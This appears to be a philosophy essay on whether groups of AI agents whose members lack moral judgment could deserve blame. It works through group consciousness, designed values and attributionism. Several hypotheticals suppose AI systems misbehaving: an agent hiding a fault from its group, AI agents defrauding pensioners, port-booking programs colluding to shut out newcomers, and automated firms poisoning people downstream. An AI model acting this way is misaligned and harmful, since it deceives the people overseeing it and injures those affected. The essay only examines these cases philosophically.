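Ned Block's example of the nation of China began as a story about a robot. Block (1978) imagines a body like yours with a group of little men inside its head. They can see a bank of lights connected to the sense organs, a set of buttons connected to the muscles, and a card with a letter on it. Each man has one simple task, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to "M" when the card reads "G" and light 17 comes on. Together, their tasks match your functional organization, so the robot behaves as you would.

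Suppose the robot cheats a friend, defends itself when he complains, and eventually admits that he is right. None of the little men inside it needs to know that the friend exists. If the robot could deserve blame, its moral judgment would be built from tasks that require no moral judgment. The clinic with its fixed rule failed to produce moral judgment in this way. Block doubts that the robot has any mental states, and especially that it feels anything.

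Block admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to feel something than a crowd of little men. But he thinks we know that we have both brains and experiences, so we know that things with brains can have experiences. We have no such knowledge of robots full of little men. He adds that such a robot's designers built it to mimic us, and that this explains its winces better than pain does.

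The point about mimicry also applies to AI agents that learn from human writing. A group of them might apologize because people in its situation usually do, so its apology would be weaker evidence of remorse than a stranger's. But children also learn to argue about fairness by copying adults, and many come to understand it. Mimicry makes it harder to tell whether a group can judge that something is wrong, but doesn't show that it can't. Block's point about brains has the same limitation, because it concerns what we know about other systems, not what is possible for them.

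Block suggests that a billion little men might be enough to represent a mind's complexity. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports an objection from Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that it would take at least 1 followed by thirty million zeros. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so our intuitions about it may be unreliable. The calculation also counts against building such a collective from members that each follow one rule. It doesn't rule out other designs, since a brain has only about a hundred billion neurons.

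### Whether it matters that the parts are agents

Even if Block's robot could be responsible, an actual group of AI agents would differ from a brain in several ways.

| | Person's brain | Human company | Group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parts agents? | No | Yes, and moral agents | Yes, but not moral agents if they are non-responsible for lack of moral judgment |
| How closely do they work together? | Very closely, within milliseconds | More loosely, through talk and documents | It depends on the design, but often through messages |
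| Who is conscious? | The person | Each member, and perhaps the company | Perhaps nobody, or perhaps only the group |
| Where do its capacities come from? | A life among other people | Its members' lives and its own history | Training, design and whatever history the group has |
| Can parts leave or be copied? | Hardly | They can leave | An operator can remove or copy them |

An imaginary alien species can help us consider whether the parts of a responsible being could themselves be agents. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) describes Antareans, who look like woolly mammoths but act much like us. They join our companies, win political office, love Shakespeare and have roughly the normal human range of vices. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own sense organs and nervous system, but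 none knows who Shakespeare was.

Schwitzgebel's topic is consciousness, but the example also applies to responsibility. If an Antarean senator took a bribe, we would blame her even if none of her insects knew what a bribe was. Schwitzgebel simply stipulates that insects could produce such behaviour, so the example doesn't show that AI agents could. It does suggest that the parts of a responsible whole can themselves be agents.

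AI agents, like dogs, might still have goals that compete with the group's. An agent trying to finish its own task might hide a fault from the others. But cells can also act against the body, as they do in cancer, and Schwitzgebel mentions the view that we are alliances of simpler organisms that came to cooperate. So the difference between AI agents and cells seems to be one of degree. A group that can't align its members' goals may fail to be a single agent, but so may a company whose departments work against each other.

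Another worry is that the agents who carry out a group's actions may be the ones to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez think that a company acts through agents, and that it is excused if the members who brought about its act are responsible for that act. Nobody could excuse Brian in this way, because his neurons can't be responsible. The same is true of a group of non-responsible AI agents, which in this respect resembles a brain more closely than a human company does. Bhargava and Velasquez add that we can't conclude that a company is responsible just because none of its members is. They are right, since none of a liver's cells is responsible and the liver isn't either.

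A more serious problem arises when the members are very capable. David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of individual people and only slightly from the relations between them. Similarly, if an Antarean had just two intelligent creatures in its hump, who talked everything over, they might seem to do all the thinking. Schwitzgebel replies that specialized parts also do much of the work in ordinary minds. A rabbit's visual system might detect a snake and only then pass that information to the rest of the rabbit. He also points out that the United States has about 300 million people who exchange vast amounts of information, whereas the two creatures only talk to each other.

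This second reply doesn't apply to a team of five AI agents. If one agent could answer a moral complaint alone and the others only passed messages along, any judgment in the answer would be that agent's, not the team's. The neuron analogy therefore fits a large group of simple programs better than a small team of sophisticated ones. But it is also hardest to explain where moral judgment would come from in a large group of simple programs.

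### Integration

A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States compares well with this. It has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Since most of what Americans see is the work of other people, he counts one three-hundredth of this visual stimulation as an exchange of information between people:

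3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

The estimate is generous, because seeing a painted wall could count as receiving a message from the decorator. Schwitzgebel accepts that people ignore most of what reaches their eyes, but says something similar is true of neurons. He also notes that if mice are conscious, they are conscious with fewer than 10⁸ neurons.

Schwitzgebel grants that consciousness requires information to guide coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, so even an enormous computer download wouldn't be conscious. He thinks the United States meets this condition too. Its army goes round mountains instead of crashing into them, and its Census Bureau keeps track of its population.

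Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires neurons to synchronize at high bandwidth, which people can't do by talking to each other. Schwitzgebel replies with a thought experiment about planet-sized aliens whose parts take hours to exchange a signal. He thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that they are conscious just because they are slow. Block, who is much more skeptical of group minds, agrees that speed is irrelevant. He imagines intelligent beings with whom we could communicate only through time-lapse photography.

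Speed matters little to responsibility. A company that takes six months to approve a dangerous heater has had time to reconsider. It matters more that information about the danger reaches whoever or whatever makes the decision, and can change that decision. In a person this usually happens without effort, as when someone smells smoke and leaves the building. In a company, an engineer's warning may go unread. AI agents could in principle copy every message to every member, but a warning can still be lost if one agent summarizes the messages for the rest and leaves it out. A group that often loses warnings may lack the knowledge or control that responsibility requires. This is a reason to examine how each group is organized rather than to exempt all groups from responsibility.

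### Whether a group could have one consciousness of its own

Schwitzgebel challenges the apparent contrast between a person, who has one stream of consciousness, and a company, which seems to have as many as it has employees. Materialists think that we are conscious because of how our matter is organized. Most of them accept that rabbits are conscious, and he thinks they should say the same of aliens who behave like us. These could include the Antareans and his "supersquids", whose detached limbs stay in contact by light signals and go on thinking as one animal. He concludes that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it also processes information, pursues goals, represents itself and has a long history of dealing with its surroundings. He allows that his argument may instead challenge materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes the United States.

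If Schwitzgebel is right, Baddorf and Collins are mistaken about real groups. But he compares the United States to a rabbit, and we don't hold rabbits morally responsible. A group could be conscious without being able to tell right from wrong, so his argument could remove at most one objection to blaming groups.

Schwitzgebel (2015) explains in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* that people who find his conclusion absurd have two options. They can look for a structural feature that consciousness requires and that individuals have but groups lack. Or they can say that consciousness doesn't nest, meaning that conscious beings can't be parts of a larger conscious being. Hilary Putnam took the second option when he stipulated that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain. Giulio Tononi's theory, which treats consciousness as a matter of integrating information,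 implies that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates more information is conscious.

Such principles can favour a collective of non-conscious members over a human one. By Putnam's principle, a company with human employees can't feel pain, because its employees can. The principle doesn't rule out pain in a company whose members are all unfeeling programs, though that company might still feel nothing. So if Baddorf is right that accountability requires the group itself to feel something, the principle would rule out blaming Boeing but not an automated competitor. Collins locates the feeling only in the member, so her account gives the opposite result and is compatible with the principle.

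However, simple rules against conscious beings having conscious parts have strange consequences. Block pointed out that if tiny conscious organisms took over the work of your neurons, Putnam's principle would make you unconscious, even though you would still insist that you weren't. Schwitzgebel adds that on Tononi's view, a big enough election could integrate more information than any voter's brain does. All the voters would then lose consciousness, perhaps because of a single postal vote, without behaving any differently.

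Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a more limited principle. Roughly, a whole isn't conscious if it behaves as though it is conscious only because some of its parts consciously represent it. The United States could not act as it does unless some Americans thought about it, so it isn't conscious. An Antarean's insects have no thoughts about the Antarean, so she can be conscious. Kammerer justifies the principle by arguing that we shouldn't attribute consciousness to something when other minds already explain what it does. For instance, a puppeteer's mind explains a puppet's movements, so nobody thinks the puppet is conscious.

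Kammerer's principle could favour a group of AI agents over a country of human citizens only if the agents did different jobs from the citizens, ones that involved no conscious thought about the group, as the insects do. Kammerer thinks that a country with simple computers in place of its citizens couldn't behave in such a complex way, but more capable programs perhaps could. If they did everything the citizens do for the country without being conscious, then those jobs wouldn't require conscious thoughts about the country, and the principle would no longer exclude a country of human citizens. If the jobs do require such thoughts, then programs that did them would have to be conscious too, and the principle would exclude both countries.

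Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that Kammerer's appeal to simplicity would also count against consciousness in people, because neurons may already explain what people do. He also describes Leo, who manages the video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of the ocean. One day Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks about what the group would lose if he stopped. The next day he feels better and doesn't need this thought. On one reading of Kammerer's principle, the group loses conscious sight of that part of the ocean on the day Leo is depressed, although its behaviour doesn't change. If blame depended on such consciousness, a group's blameworthiness could depend on one employee's private mood, which is hard to believe.

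### History and copying

People learn to judge right and wrong by growing up among others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that children gradually acquire moral sentiments partly by taking part in moral talk before they are fully moral agents. A company can go through something similar when customers complain and courts fine it. But a group of AI agents may have begun work only this morning, and such a group has no past of its own, even if its members have learned a lot from human writing.

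Some philosophers think a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker has the right kind of history. On their view, Swampman, an imaginary man formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, means nothing by his words. A new group of AI agents isn't much like Swampman, because its members learned to use words by training on what people have written. Still, seeing how someone responds to criticism over many years gives us better evidence that she understands wrongdoing, and nobody has this evidence about a new group.

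Fred Dretske raised a related objection, that a conscious being's representations can't get their meaning from other people's conventions. We don't make a column of mercury conscious by calling it a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that the people who give the United States its representations are inside it. This answer doesn't work for a group of AI agents if its records mean something only because human operators, who aren't members, interpret them in a certain way.

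Unlike neurons, the members of a collective can leave it, but a change of parts doesn't seem to undermine responsibility. The Antarean's insects can leave a badly injured body and march to a new one, and she remembers what she thought on the way. A company also remains the same company when employees leave. It is harder to say whether responsibility survives copying. Suppose that a group of AI agents defrauds some pensioners, and its operator then makes two copies of the whole group and deletes the original. Both copies have the original's records, rules and habits.

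On the Humean view, we can blame someone for a past act if she has the same relevant character traits as the person who did it. This would make both copies blameworthy for the fraud, but also any unrelated group that had similar traits and had never cheated anyone. The *Routledge Encyclopedia* gives an example of such reasoning from the partition of India, when Hindus and Muslims justified attacks on strangers by what others of the same religion had done elsewhere. A better account would also require a causal connection to the original group, which both copies have. Groups of people can raise the same puzzle, since a nation can split in two. The puzzle is about who inherits the blame, and gives us no reason to doubt that the original group was to blame for the fraud.

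## Control and values that were designed by others

The AI agents that defrauded the pensioners may have been pursuing goals that their developers gave them. Some philosophers think this would excuse the whole group, whatever it could understand or feel. On their view, an agent controls what it does only if it acts on its own values, and values aren't its own if somebody else installed them by bypassing the agent's control over its mind.

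### Mele's two philosophers

The argument draws on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has worked out over many years. Their dean wants more work from Beth. He secretly hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase her old ones. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much, and endorses her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth isn't. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way.

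In Mele's 1995 account, a value isn't authentically an agent's own if it is compelled, and it is compelled only if nothing she could voluntarily do would remove or greatly weaken it. A value she can't shed can still be her own if she arranged this herself, for instance by paying a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes for good. Mele extends the idea to agents that never had other values. If a devil creates someone with values she can't shed, Mele thinks those values are compelled, even though the devil hasn't bypassed her control over her mind, because she had none yet.

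Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this to machines. They observe that critics of robot responsibility usually pick a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next model. So they grant robots every capacity that moral agency might require, including emotions and critical reflection, and argue that robots might still not be responsible, because engineers gave them these capacities. They think learning doesn't change this. A robot can learn things that surprise its makers, but only if it has a goal, such as seeking higher scores from a reward function that rates outcomes. Its engineers have to supply that goal, and the robot can't get rid of it. Their *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) defends the same conclusion and extends it to hybrids of people and machines.

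Hakli and Mäkelä have a different argument against blaming companies and other human groups. People set up a group for their own purpose, which becomes the core of the group's values. They also choose its decision procedure. A court may reach a verdict that all its judges reject, but only because people wanted a court whose verdicts follow from its premises. And a group acts only through members who control their own contributions. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that the ultimate responsibility lies with the members, and that it would be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right.

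If all the members are non-responsible, this last step fails, because they can't take over the responsibility. The point about purposes still applies, but outsiders chose the purpose. A collective of programs is therefore more like a robot than a tennis club.

Maike Albertzart's claim that group agents can't deliberate about their ends supports the same conclusion. If she is right, a company can work out how to raise its profits but not whether profit is worth pursuing. This is hard to reconcile with what some organizations do. Suppose a charity eradicates the disease it was founded to fight. Its trustees will probably debate whether to close the charity or take up another disease. The trustees also do the thinking when the charity chooses between two vaccines, so anyone who believes that groups deliberate about means needs a special reason to say that only the trustees, and not the charity,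 deliberate about ends. Albertzart's claim is more plausible for a collective of programs whose main goal is in a file that none of its procedures can change, though another collective might have a procedure for changing its goal.

### Why Courtenage exempts human collectives

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, agrees that design excuses machines but thinks companies can be responsible. He begins by distinguishing the options an agent has from its ability to choose among them. Suppose X wants Z to suffer, and secretly stands ready to stop Y from doing anything that would spare Z. Y willingly empties Z's bank account, so X never has to step in. Y had fewer options than he thought, but he did what he wanted and is responsible for it. If X instead tampers with Y's mind until Y can't conceive of any intention except harming Z, Y isn't responsible.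 Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for a version of this, in which the victims do exactly as they wish but somebody else has given them their wishes.

Courtenage thinks that every designed entity is in the position of such a victim. People create a machine or a company to achieve some goal, and to be sure that it will, they have to shape what it wants and how it chooses. He adds that List's approach can't take account of this, because List judges machines by what we can observe, and we can't observe covert manipulation. This is a little unfair to List, who treats successful interpretation only as evidence of agency. But List's control condition doesn't mention an agent's history, so he still needs to say whether Beth meets it.

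So far, the argument would also excuse companies, since their founders design them. Courtenage replies that a company's will supervenes on the wills of its members, which means roughly that the company can't want something different unless its members differ in some way too. The founders didn't design the members, so if the directors come to care about rivers, they can give the company an environmental policy that its founders never thought of. He thinks manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, so a partly free company isn't excused. Engineers and users can revise a machine too, but they aren't parts of it, so he doesn't count their freedom as the machine's.

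A collective made up only of programs also supervenes on its members. But those members have designers, so on this reasoning the collective has no undesigned will to draw on, and its design permanently excuses it, just as it would excuse a single machine. The exemption for human collectives doesn't depend on their members being responsible, though. A gang of six-year-olds would pass this test because nobody designed their wills, so Courtenage would have to excuse the gang on the different ground that children don't know enough about harm. His argument therefore applies to designed members, not to every kind of non-responsible member.

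Having human members doesn't always free a collective from its design, either. ACME's constitution makes its employees' concern for the forest irrelevant to what the company does, so their freedom doesn't make the company any less bound by its design in how it treats the forest. Courtenage would apparently have to excuse ACME for cutting the forest down.

The appeal to members also conflicts with Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. They think the members' control over a group is a reason not to blame the group, while Courtenage thinks it makes blaming the group possible. If a company is free only because its directors are, the directors may seem to be the ones in control. List, by contrast, says that people constitute group agents but only cause machines to behave as they do. He suggests that machines may therefore become more autonomous than groups, since they can run with little or no human input.

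### Upbringing

An obvious reply is that nobody chooses the values she starts with. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that what matters is how an agent's character was determined, not whether it was. They imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who adopts his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he grows uncomfortable, reflects on what he has done, and becomes a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot doing the same.

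But Hakli and Mäkelä grant robots every capacity, including the ability to reflect on their values and adopt the best-supported ones. Such a robot could seemingly shed most of the values its makers gave it. Its reward function would remain, but people have something similar. Hunger, pain and the wish for approval steer a baby's learning long before she can reflect on them, and a hunger striker can refuse food but can't decide to stop being hungry. If an agent isn't responsible because it learned its values with the help of even one motive it can't shed, then people aren't responsible either. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that evolution, unlike an engineer, isn't an agent, because they say a compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent.

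Mele's own work gives them less support than the story of Beth suggests. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, argues that a person is not responsible for an act if four things are true:

1. For years, until manipulators intervened, her values kept her from even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. The manipulators, without her consent and through no fault of hers, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the act attracted her.
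4. As a result, either she could not bring herself to do otherwise, or any value that might have led her to do otherwise also came from the manipulation.

Mele's main example is an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become kind, and who wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. A newly built group of AI agents doesn't meet the first two conditions, because it has no earlier values to lose. Mele also discusses "instant agents", imaginary beings who begin to exist with a full set of beliefs and values. He says he is agnostic about whether they could be responsible for the first thing they do. One of them, Athena, appears by magic but can shed any of her values, and he sees no reason why she couldn't hold those values autonomously. A collective that could abandon any of its goals for good reasons would resemble Athena more than the devil's creature.

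Mele's conditions apply more easily to a collective that already has a history. Suppose a group of AI agents had refused for years to cheat anyone, and was responsible for having become so scrupulous. If an intruder rewrote the group's values overnight, the group would have a better excuse for committing fraud afterward than a group built from the beginning to commit fraud. This would surprise anyone who thinks design is the worst kind of manipulation.

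Small children are a harder case. Mele imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who has never been responsible for anything. While he sleeps, manipulators give him a nastier boy's values, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Michael McKenna thinks it makes no difference how a young child gets his first values, since he can't control them either way. Mele is inclined to excuse Mickey, partly because the boy had already shaped his old values a little by learning from the consequences of what he did. If Mele is right, an agent's past can affect whether it is to blame, even if it was not yet responsible for anything. So if an operator retrains a group of programs after the group has worked for months, the retraining might excuse what the group does next, even if the group wasn't yet a moral agent.

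List compares designers with the parents of adults only to show that designers aren't automatically to blame. We excuse the parents of adult children partly because we think the children now control their own lives, so the comparison can't establish that a machine controls what it does. Parents also differ from designers in that their influence is limited, since a child has her own temperament and meets other people. Most parents hope that she will eventually judge for herself, while a company that builds a purchasing agent generally wants it to keep doing that job.

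Courtenage admits that the difference could become one of degree. He imagines engineers who give a robot only the goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and let it learn how. Such a weak design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, although he doesn't say where the threshold lies. But it seems wrong to measure freedom by how general a goal is. "Make as much money as possible" is very general, yet a collective that could never question it would be no freer than one whose only goal was to sell umbrellas. A general goal gives an agent more options, but Courtenage distinguishes having options from being able to choose, and says the ability to choose is what matters.

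### Accepting that manipulated agents are responsible

Other philosophers deny that an agent's history matters to its responsibility. According to Harry Frankfurt, how someone came to have a desire makes no difference to his responsibility for acting on it, as long as he is wholeheartedly behind the desire and it fits with the rest of his psychology. Gary Watson doesn't see why being determined by somebody's purpose should be worse for freedom than being determined by nature. On their view, Beth is responsible for what she does after the brainwashing, and a group of AI agents that stands behind its goals isn't excused by the fact that someone designed it.

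This is hard to accept about the kind woman on her first morning as a killer, but our reluctance may come from what the manipulators took from her. Another of Mele's examples, which Gudmunsen discusses in the thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, removes that factor by using someone who never had other values. Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom because she has calculated that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will think carefully and then do exactly what she wants. Some people think Ernie isn't responsible. But suppose the same atoms had come together in the usual way, and an identical man had reasoned his way to the same act. It would be odd if he controlled what he did and Ernie didn't, when the only difference is what Diana had in mind before Ernie was born.

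Gudmunsen's thesis nevertheless tries to find a relevant difference between them, proposing that an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if the causal source of the act is another agent's action. The causal source is the earlier factor with the most stable causal connection to the act, roughly the one that would still have led to it if other circumstances had changed. Diana's intervention meets this description, while an ordinary mother's influence usually doesn't. The thesis concludes that most designed agents lack autonomy, but that agents shaped by evolution or chance might have it. Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* argues that all the mainstream theories of responsibility leave room for responsible designed agents, though some make such agents much harder to build.

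### Goals that nobody designed

Some collectives have goals that no one gave them. List mentions systems that evolve in an artificial environment without a human designer, and goals could also arise from how a group's members interact. Suppose twenty shipping firms each use a program to book unloading slots at a port. The programs begin to trade favours, then keep records of who owes what, and then turn away any program without a record. After a year they are working together to keep new firms out, and they change tactics whenever the port authority changes its rules. None of the twenty firms asked for this, and the instructions they wrote don't mention newcomers. Let's assume the programs are organized well enough to be a group agent.

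The port collective may be autonomous by the thesis's test, since no designer's action seems to be the causal source of what it does. However, its members are agents too, and its goal came from what they did. If members count as other agents, every group agent will fail the test, including human ones. The test therefore needs an exception for a group's own members, which would let the port collective pass. Hakli and Mäkelä would still say that the collective's goal is compelled if it can't give that goal up, since a compulsion can come from something that isn't an agent. Courtenage's reasoning gives no clear answer. Some firm's design produced each program's will, but nobody designed the collective to keep newcomers out, so it is hard to say who is supposed to have manipulated it.

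Watson's point also applies to goals that arose by accident. If deliberately installed goals give an agent no less control than naturally acquired ones, then accidental goals give it no more. A person can pick up a habit by accident and be unable to break it. Nobody made the port collective want to exclude newcomers, but it may still be unable to stop. It would have more control if it could notice what it was doing, consider an excluded firm's complaint, and give up the practice because the complaint was a good one. The same test is reasonable for collectives with designers. It is hard to see why having a designer should excuse a collective that passes, and a collective that fails lacks an important kind of control wherever its goals came from.

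The lack of a designer matters more when we look for a human to blame. We can blame the dean for what he did to Beth, but no one decided that the port should be closed to newcomers. People can still be responsible for results they didn't specify. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas et al., 2021) argues that when software designs a faulty product, the software's developers and the product designers who used it are responsible. Similarly, the shipping firms released their programs into a shared system and may never have checked what the programs were doing there. If the port authority received complaints from excluded firms and ignored them, it would be easier to blame than any of the twenty.

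## Blameworthiness without moral understanding

A collective that cannot give up a bad goal lacks a kind of control that most theories of responsibility require. Attributionists think it may still be blameworthy. To them, an agent is blameworthy if its conduct expresses an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason, even if the agent could not have judged better. Control matters only indirectly. For example, attributionists excuse you for failing to save a drowning child if you can't swim, because your failure reveals nothing bad about how you regard the child.

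This view would make it much easier for a collective of non-responsible members to deserve blame. The clinic's fixed rule didn't give it moral judgment, but a group would only have to judge what gives it a reason to act, and it could do that badly without any grasp of morality.

### ACME and Wonka Co.

Piovarchy supports attributionism with the example of ACME, the company whose constitution bars it from considering environmental reasons in its decisions. Under List and Pettit's conditions, ACME is excused because it lacks the control or the capacity for judgment that they require. Piovarchy calls such defects local because the company may reason well about everything else.

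He finds this excuse unconvincing and compares ACME with Wonka Co., which poisons a river because it doesn't know what its waste does and has no reason to check. Wonka's conduct expresses no view about poisoning people. ACME knows that its waste will harm the villagers and dumps it anyway, so it treats the harm as no reason to stop. ACME has nothing against the villagers and barely thinks about them, but they blame it for this very lack of concern.

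The contrast between ACME and Wonka holds only if ACME's constitution leaves it able to know the facts. A company that shredded every groundwater report unread would be harder to distinguish from Wonka, except that it would have had good reason to read the reports.

A company can make such a judgment even if everyone in it disagrees. Piovarchy says that Volkswagen would be blameworthy for breaking emissions laws even if all its members had thought this immoral. He still thinks members' support can affect how much blame a group deserves. A government seems more blameworthy for an immoral policy if every voter backed it than if 51 per cent did. But if a group's procedure regularly overrides its members, he treats this as a bias in the group, which can make it more blameworthy. The point about support isn't easily applied to programs. A hundred copies of one program might always vote the same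 way, and we would learn little from their unanimity about how committed the group was to its decision.

Piovarchy also sees blame as a form of protest against the attitude a wrong expresses. The villagers can protest against ACME's attitude even if ACME will never feel guilty, so Piovarchy can set aside Thompson's objection that groups can't care about people.

### Psychopaths

The debate about ACME resembles an older one about psychopaths. Philosophers usually discuss an idealized psychopath, who reasons well in general but can't see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. He knows that stabbing people hurts and kills them. He has no concept of moral standing, so he can't think that his victim's moral standing is no reason to stop, but he can think that the victim's pain is no reason to stop.

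Talbert (2021), in *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, compares three views of the psychopath. Gary Watson thinks the psychopath is cruel, but that resentment is out of place because we can't hold him to moral demands he is unable to grasp. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* similarly accepts that psychopaths' actions express their vices, and treats whether they are proper targets of resentment and punishment as a separate question. Dana Nelkin thinks the psychopath is not even cruel. Talbert thinks we can resent the psychopath much as we resent anyone else who knowingly hurts us.

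Talbert imagines two people who each knowingly injure you because it helps them get what they want. Neither asks whether this is justified. The first could have recognized that it was wrong, but the second is a psychopath and couldn't. Talbert doubts that this ability, which the first person never used, could make only that person a fit target of resentment.

Nelkin objects that failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. She uses Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature that can judge only that something tastes good or that an action would lead to a tasty meal. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops can.

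She also imagines a psychopath who enjoys seeing other people have a good time. She thinks he isn't kind, since he does nothing for their sake, and infers that the ordinary psychopath isn't cruel. Talbert answers that we can appreciate a stranger's help even when he truthfully says that it was his pleasure. The cheerful psychopath may not be kind in the strict sense, but he values something we think people ought to value, and the cruel one dismisses something we think people ought to care about.

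Nelkin thinks that blameworthy indifference involves being aware of something and still not caring. Talbert points out that this requires actual moral understanding, not just the capacity for it. If people deserved blame only for knowingly rejecting morality, many ordinary wrongdoers would escape blame because they never thought about whether they were doing wrong.

This is a good reply if the question is what an action expresses. But an unused ability may also matter because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have avoided. Piovarchy replies that control theorists demand an ability to do better largely because blame hurts, and people shouldn't suffer what they couldn't avoid. Groups feel no pain and have weaker claims to consideration, so he argues that this reason carries less weight for them. Piovarchy, who has defended control accounts in other work, allows that someone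 might require control of individuals but not of groups.

His answer would also cover a collective of unfeeling programs, but it removes only one objection to blaming them. Blaming a lift for getting stuck does no harm, even though the lift doesn't deserve it. To show that a group deserves blame, attributionists have to rely on the claim that a judgment like ACME's is objectionable enough to warrant it.

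### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Someone who thinks ACME is blameworthy but wants to keep the control condition can look for an earlier time when the company had control. In *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, de Haan (2023) takes this approach to groups that destroy their own capacity for moral judgment. A company might ban moral considerations from its agenda, or reorganize itself so that warnings from the factory floor no longer reach the board. An intelligence agency might hand all moral questions to a unit that has no influence over its operations. A culture of greed isn't enough to destroy this capacity, because employees who would lose their jobs for speaking up can still speak up, and their colleagues can listen.

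De Haan compares such a group to a man who hypnotizes himself so that he will rob a bank. During the robbery he shoots a teller, which he had not planned. Reasoning with him while he is hypnotized would be useless. But once the hypnosis ends, we can blame him for the shooting as well as the robbery, because he brought his condition on himself. A group likewise has a duty to maintain its capacity for moral judgment. If it loses that capacity through its own fault and later regains it, it becomes responsible for what it did in between. De Haan thinks a group can always regain it, since its members or outsiders can change its constitution.

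Lambrecht, in *Self-induced Moral Incapacity, Collective Responsibility, and Attributability*, argues that for a group that has regained its moral capacity to be blameworthy for its earlier acts, it must also be the same agent as the group that disabled itself, or have the right kind of connection to it. This is because the reorganizations that removed and restored the capacity may have changed the group so much that those acts no longer belong to it. Otherwise a company could disable itself, do what it liked, and then blame a predecessor that no longer exists.

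Piovarchy's objection that the later wrong may have been unforeseeable is a problem for the comparison with the bank robber. A man who plans a robbery can foresee that someone may get shot, but a company that loses track of its safety reports in a merger may have no idea that it will poison a river ten years later. De Haan would call this negligence. He says that a group that disabled itself by accident may be less to blame than one that did so on purpose, but that both are responsible for the same acts. This partly answers Piovarchy's other objection, that tracing assigns too much blame, but it does less to answer the one about foresight.

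Tracing can't make ACME itself blameworthy, since ACME never had the capacity for moral understanding. De Haan accepts this sort of result. He holds that people who design a group to be amoral are responsible for what it does, and that if they have died, some members may be to blame for not reforming it.

A collective that has only ever had non-responsible members is in the same position as ACME. On de Haan's account, a group can grasp moral reasons only because its members can, so a collective whose members never could has no earlier competence to trace its blame to. Tracing works only for a collective that once had suitable members, such as the insurer that replaced its clerks and managers with programs. Even then, the insurer would have to regain its capacity, perhaps by hiring people again, and Lambrecht would also require that its earlier acts still be attributable to it after these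 changes.

### A chemical company run by programs

Attributionism doesn't require any earlier competence. Suppose a chemical company consists of several hundred simple programs. Some measure what it discharges into a river, and some estimate from medical records how many people downstream will fall ill. Others forecast revenue, compare plans and open the valves. The programs that compare plans receive the illness estimates as just more numbers and give them no weight. The company discharges the waste, and people fall ill.

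No single program both recognizes that people will suffer and decides to go ahead, but the company as a whole arguably does both. If acting on the judgment that people's pain is no reason to stop is enough for blame, the company may be blameworthy even though none of its members is. Its capacity for evaluative judgment would be assembled from members' capacities of a different kind. Knudsen (2023) calls such a group capacity "firmly emergent" in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility*.

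The company probably hasn't judged anything about pain, though. If an engineer deleted the estimates of illness, the company would still discharge the same amount of waste. Giving a harm no weight has the same effect as never considering it, so the company may be no worse than Wonka.

The case is stronger if the company uses the estimates for other purposes. Suppose it offers settlements to the families most likely to fall ill, on condition that they keep quiet, and times its discharges so that doctors won't notice a pattern. The estimates now affect many of its decisions but never count against the discharge itself. A psychopath treats other people's pain in much the same way, as a fact to take into account in his plans. ACME's bribes to officials suggest a similar attitude.

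### The dilemma about single AI agents

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some current or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy for what they do. They begin with a human taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because turning back would take too long and nobody is watching. Travis doesn't want to hurt the man, but he shows a lack of good will. They think the conduct of some AI systems can show the same lack. A self-driving taxi whose only aim was profit would be an obvious candidate.

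Anyone who uses attributionism to defend the possibility of a blameworthy collective of non-responsible members therefore faces a dilemma:

- If the standard for blame is low, capable AI agents may meet it on their own. A collective of them could be blameworthy, but its members wouldn't be non-responsible.
- If the standard is high enough to exempt those agents, we need a reason to think that a collective of them could meet it.

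The chemical company seems to avoid the dilemma, because its members are too simple to meet even a low standard. But Psychlops might also meet a standard that low, and so might a fox that knowingly kills a hen. Few people would call either blameworthy, so attributionists have good reason to set a higher standard.

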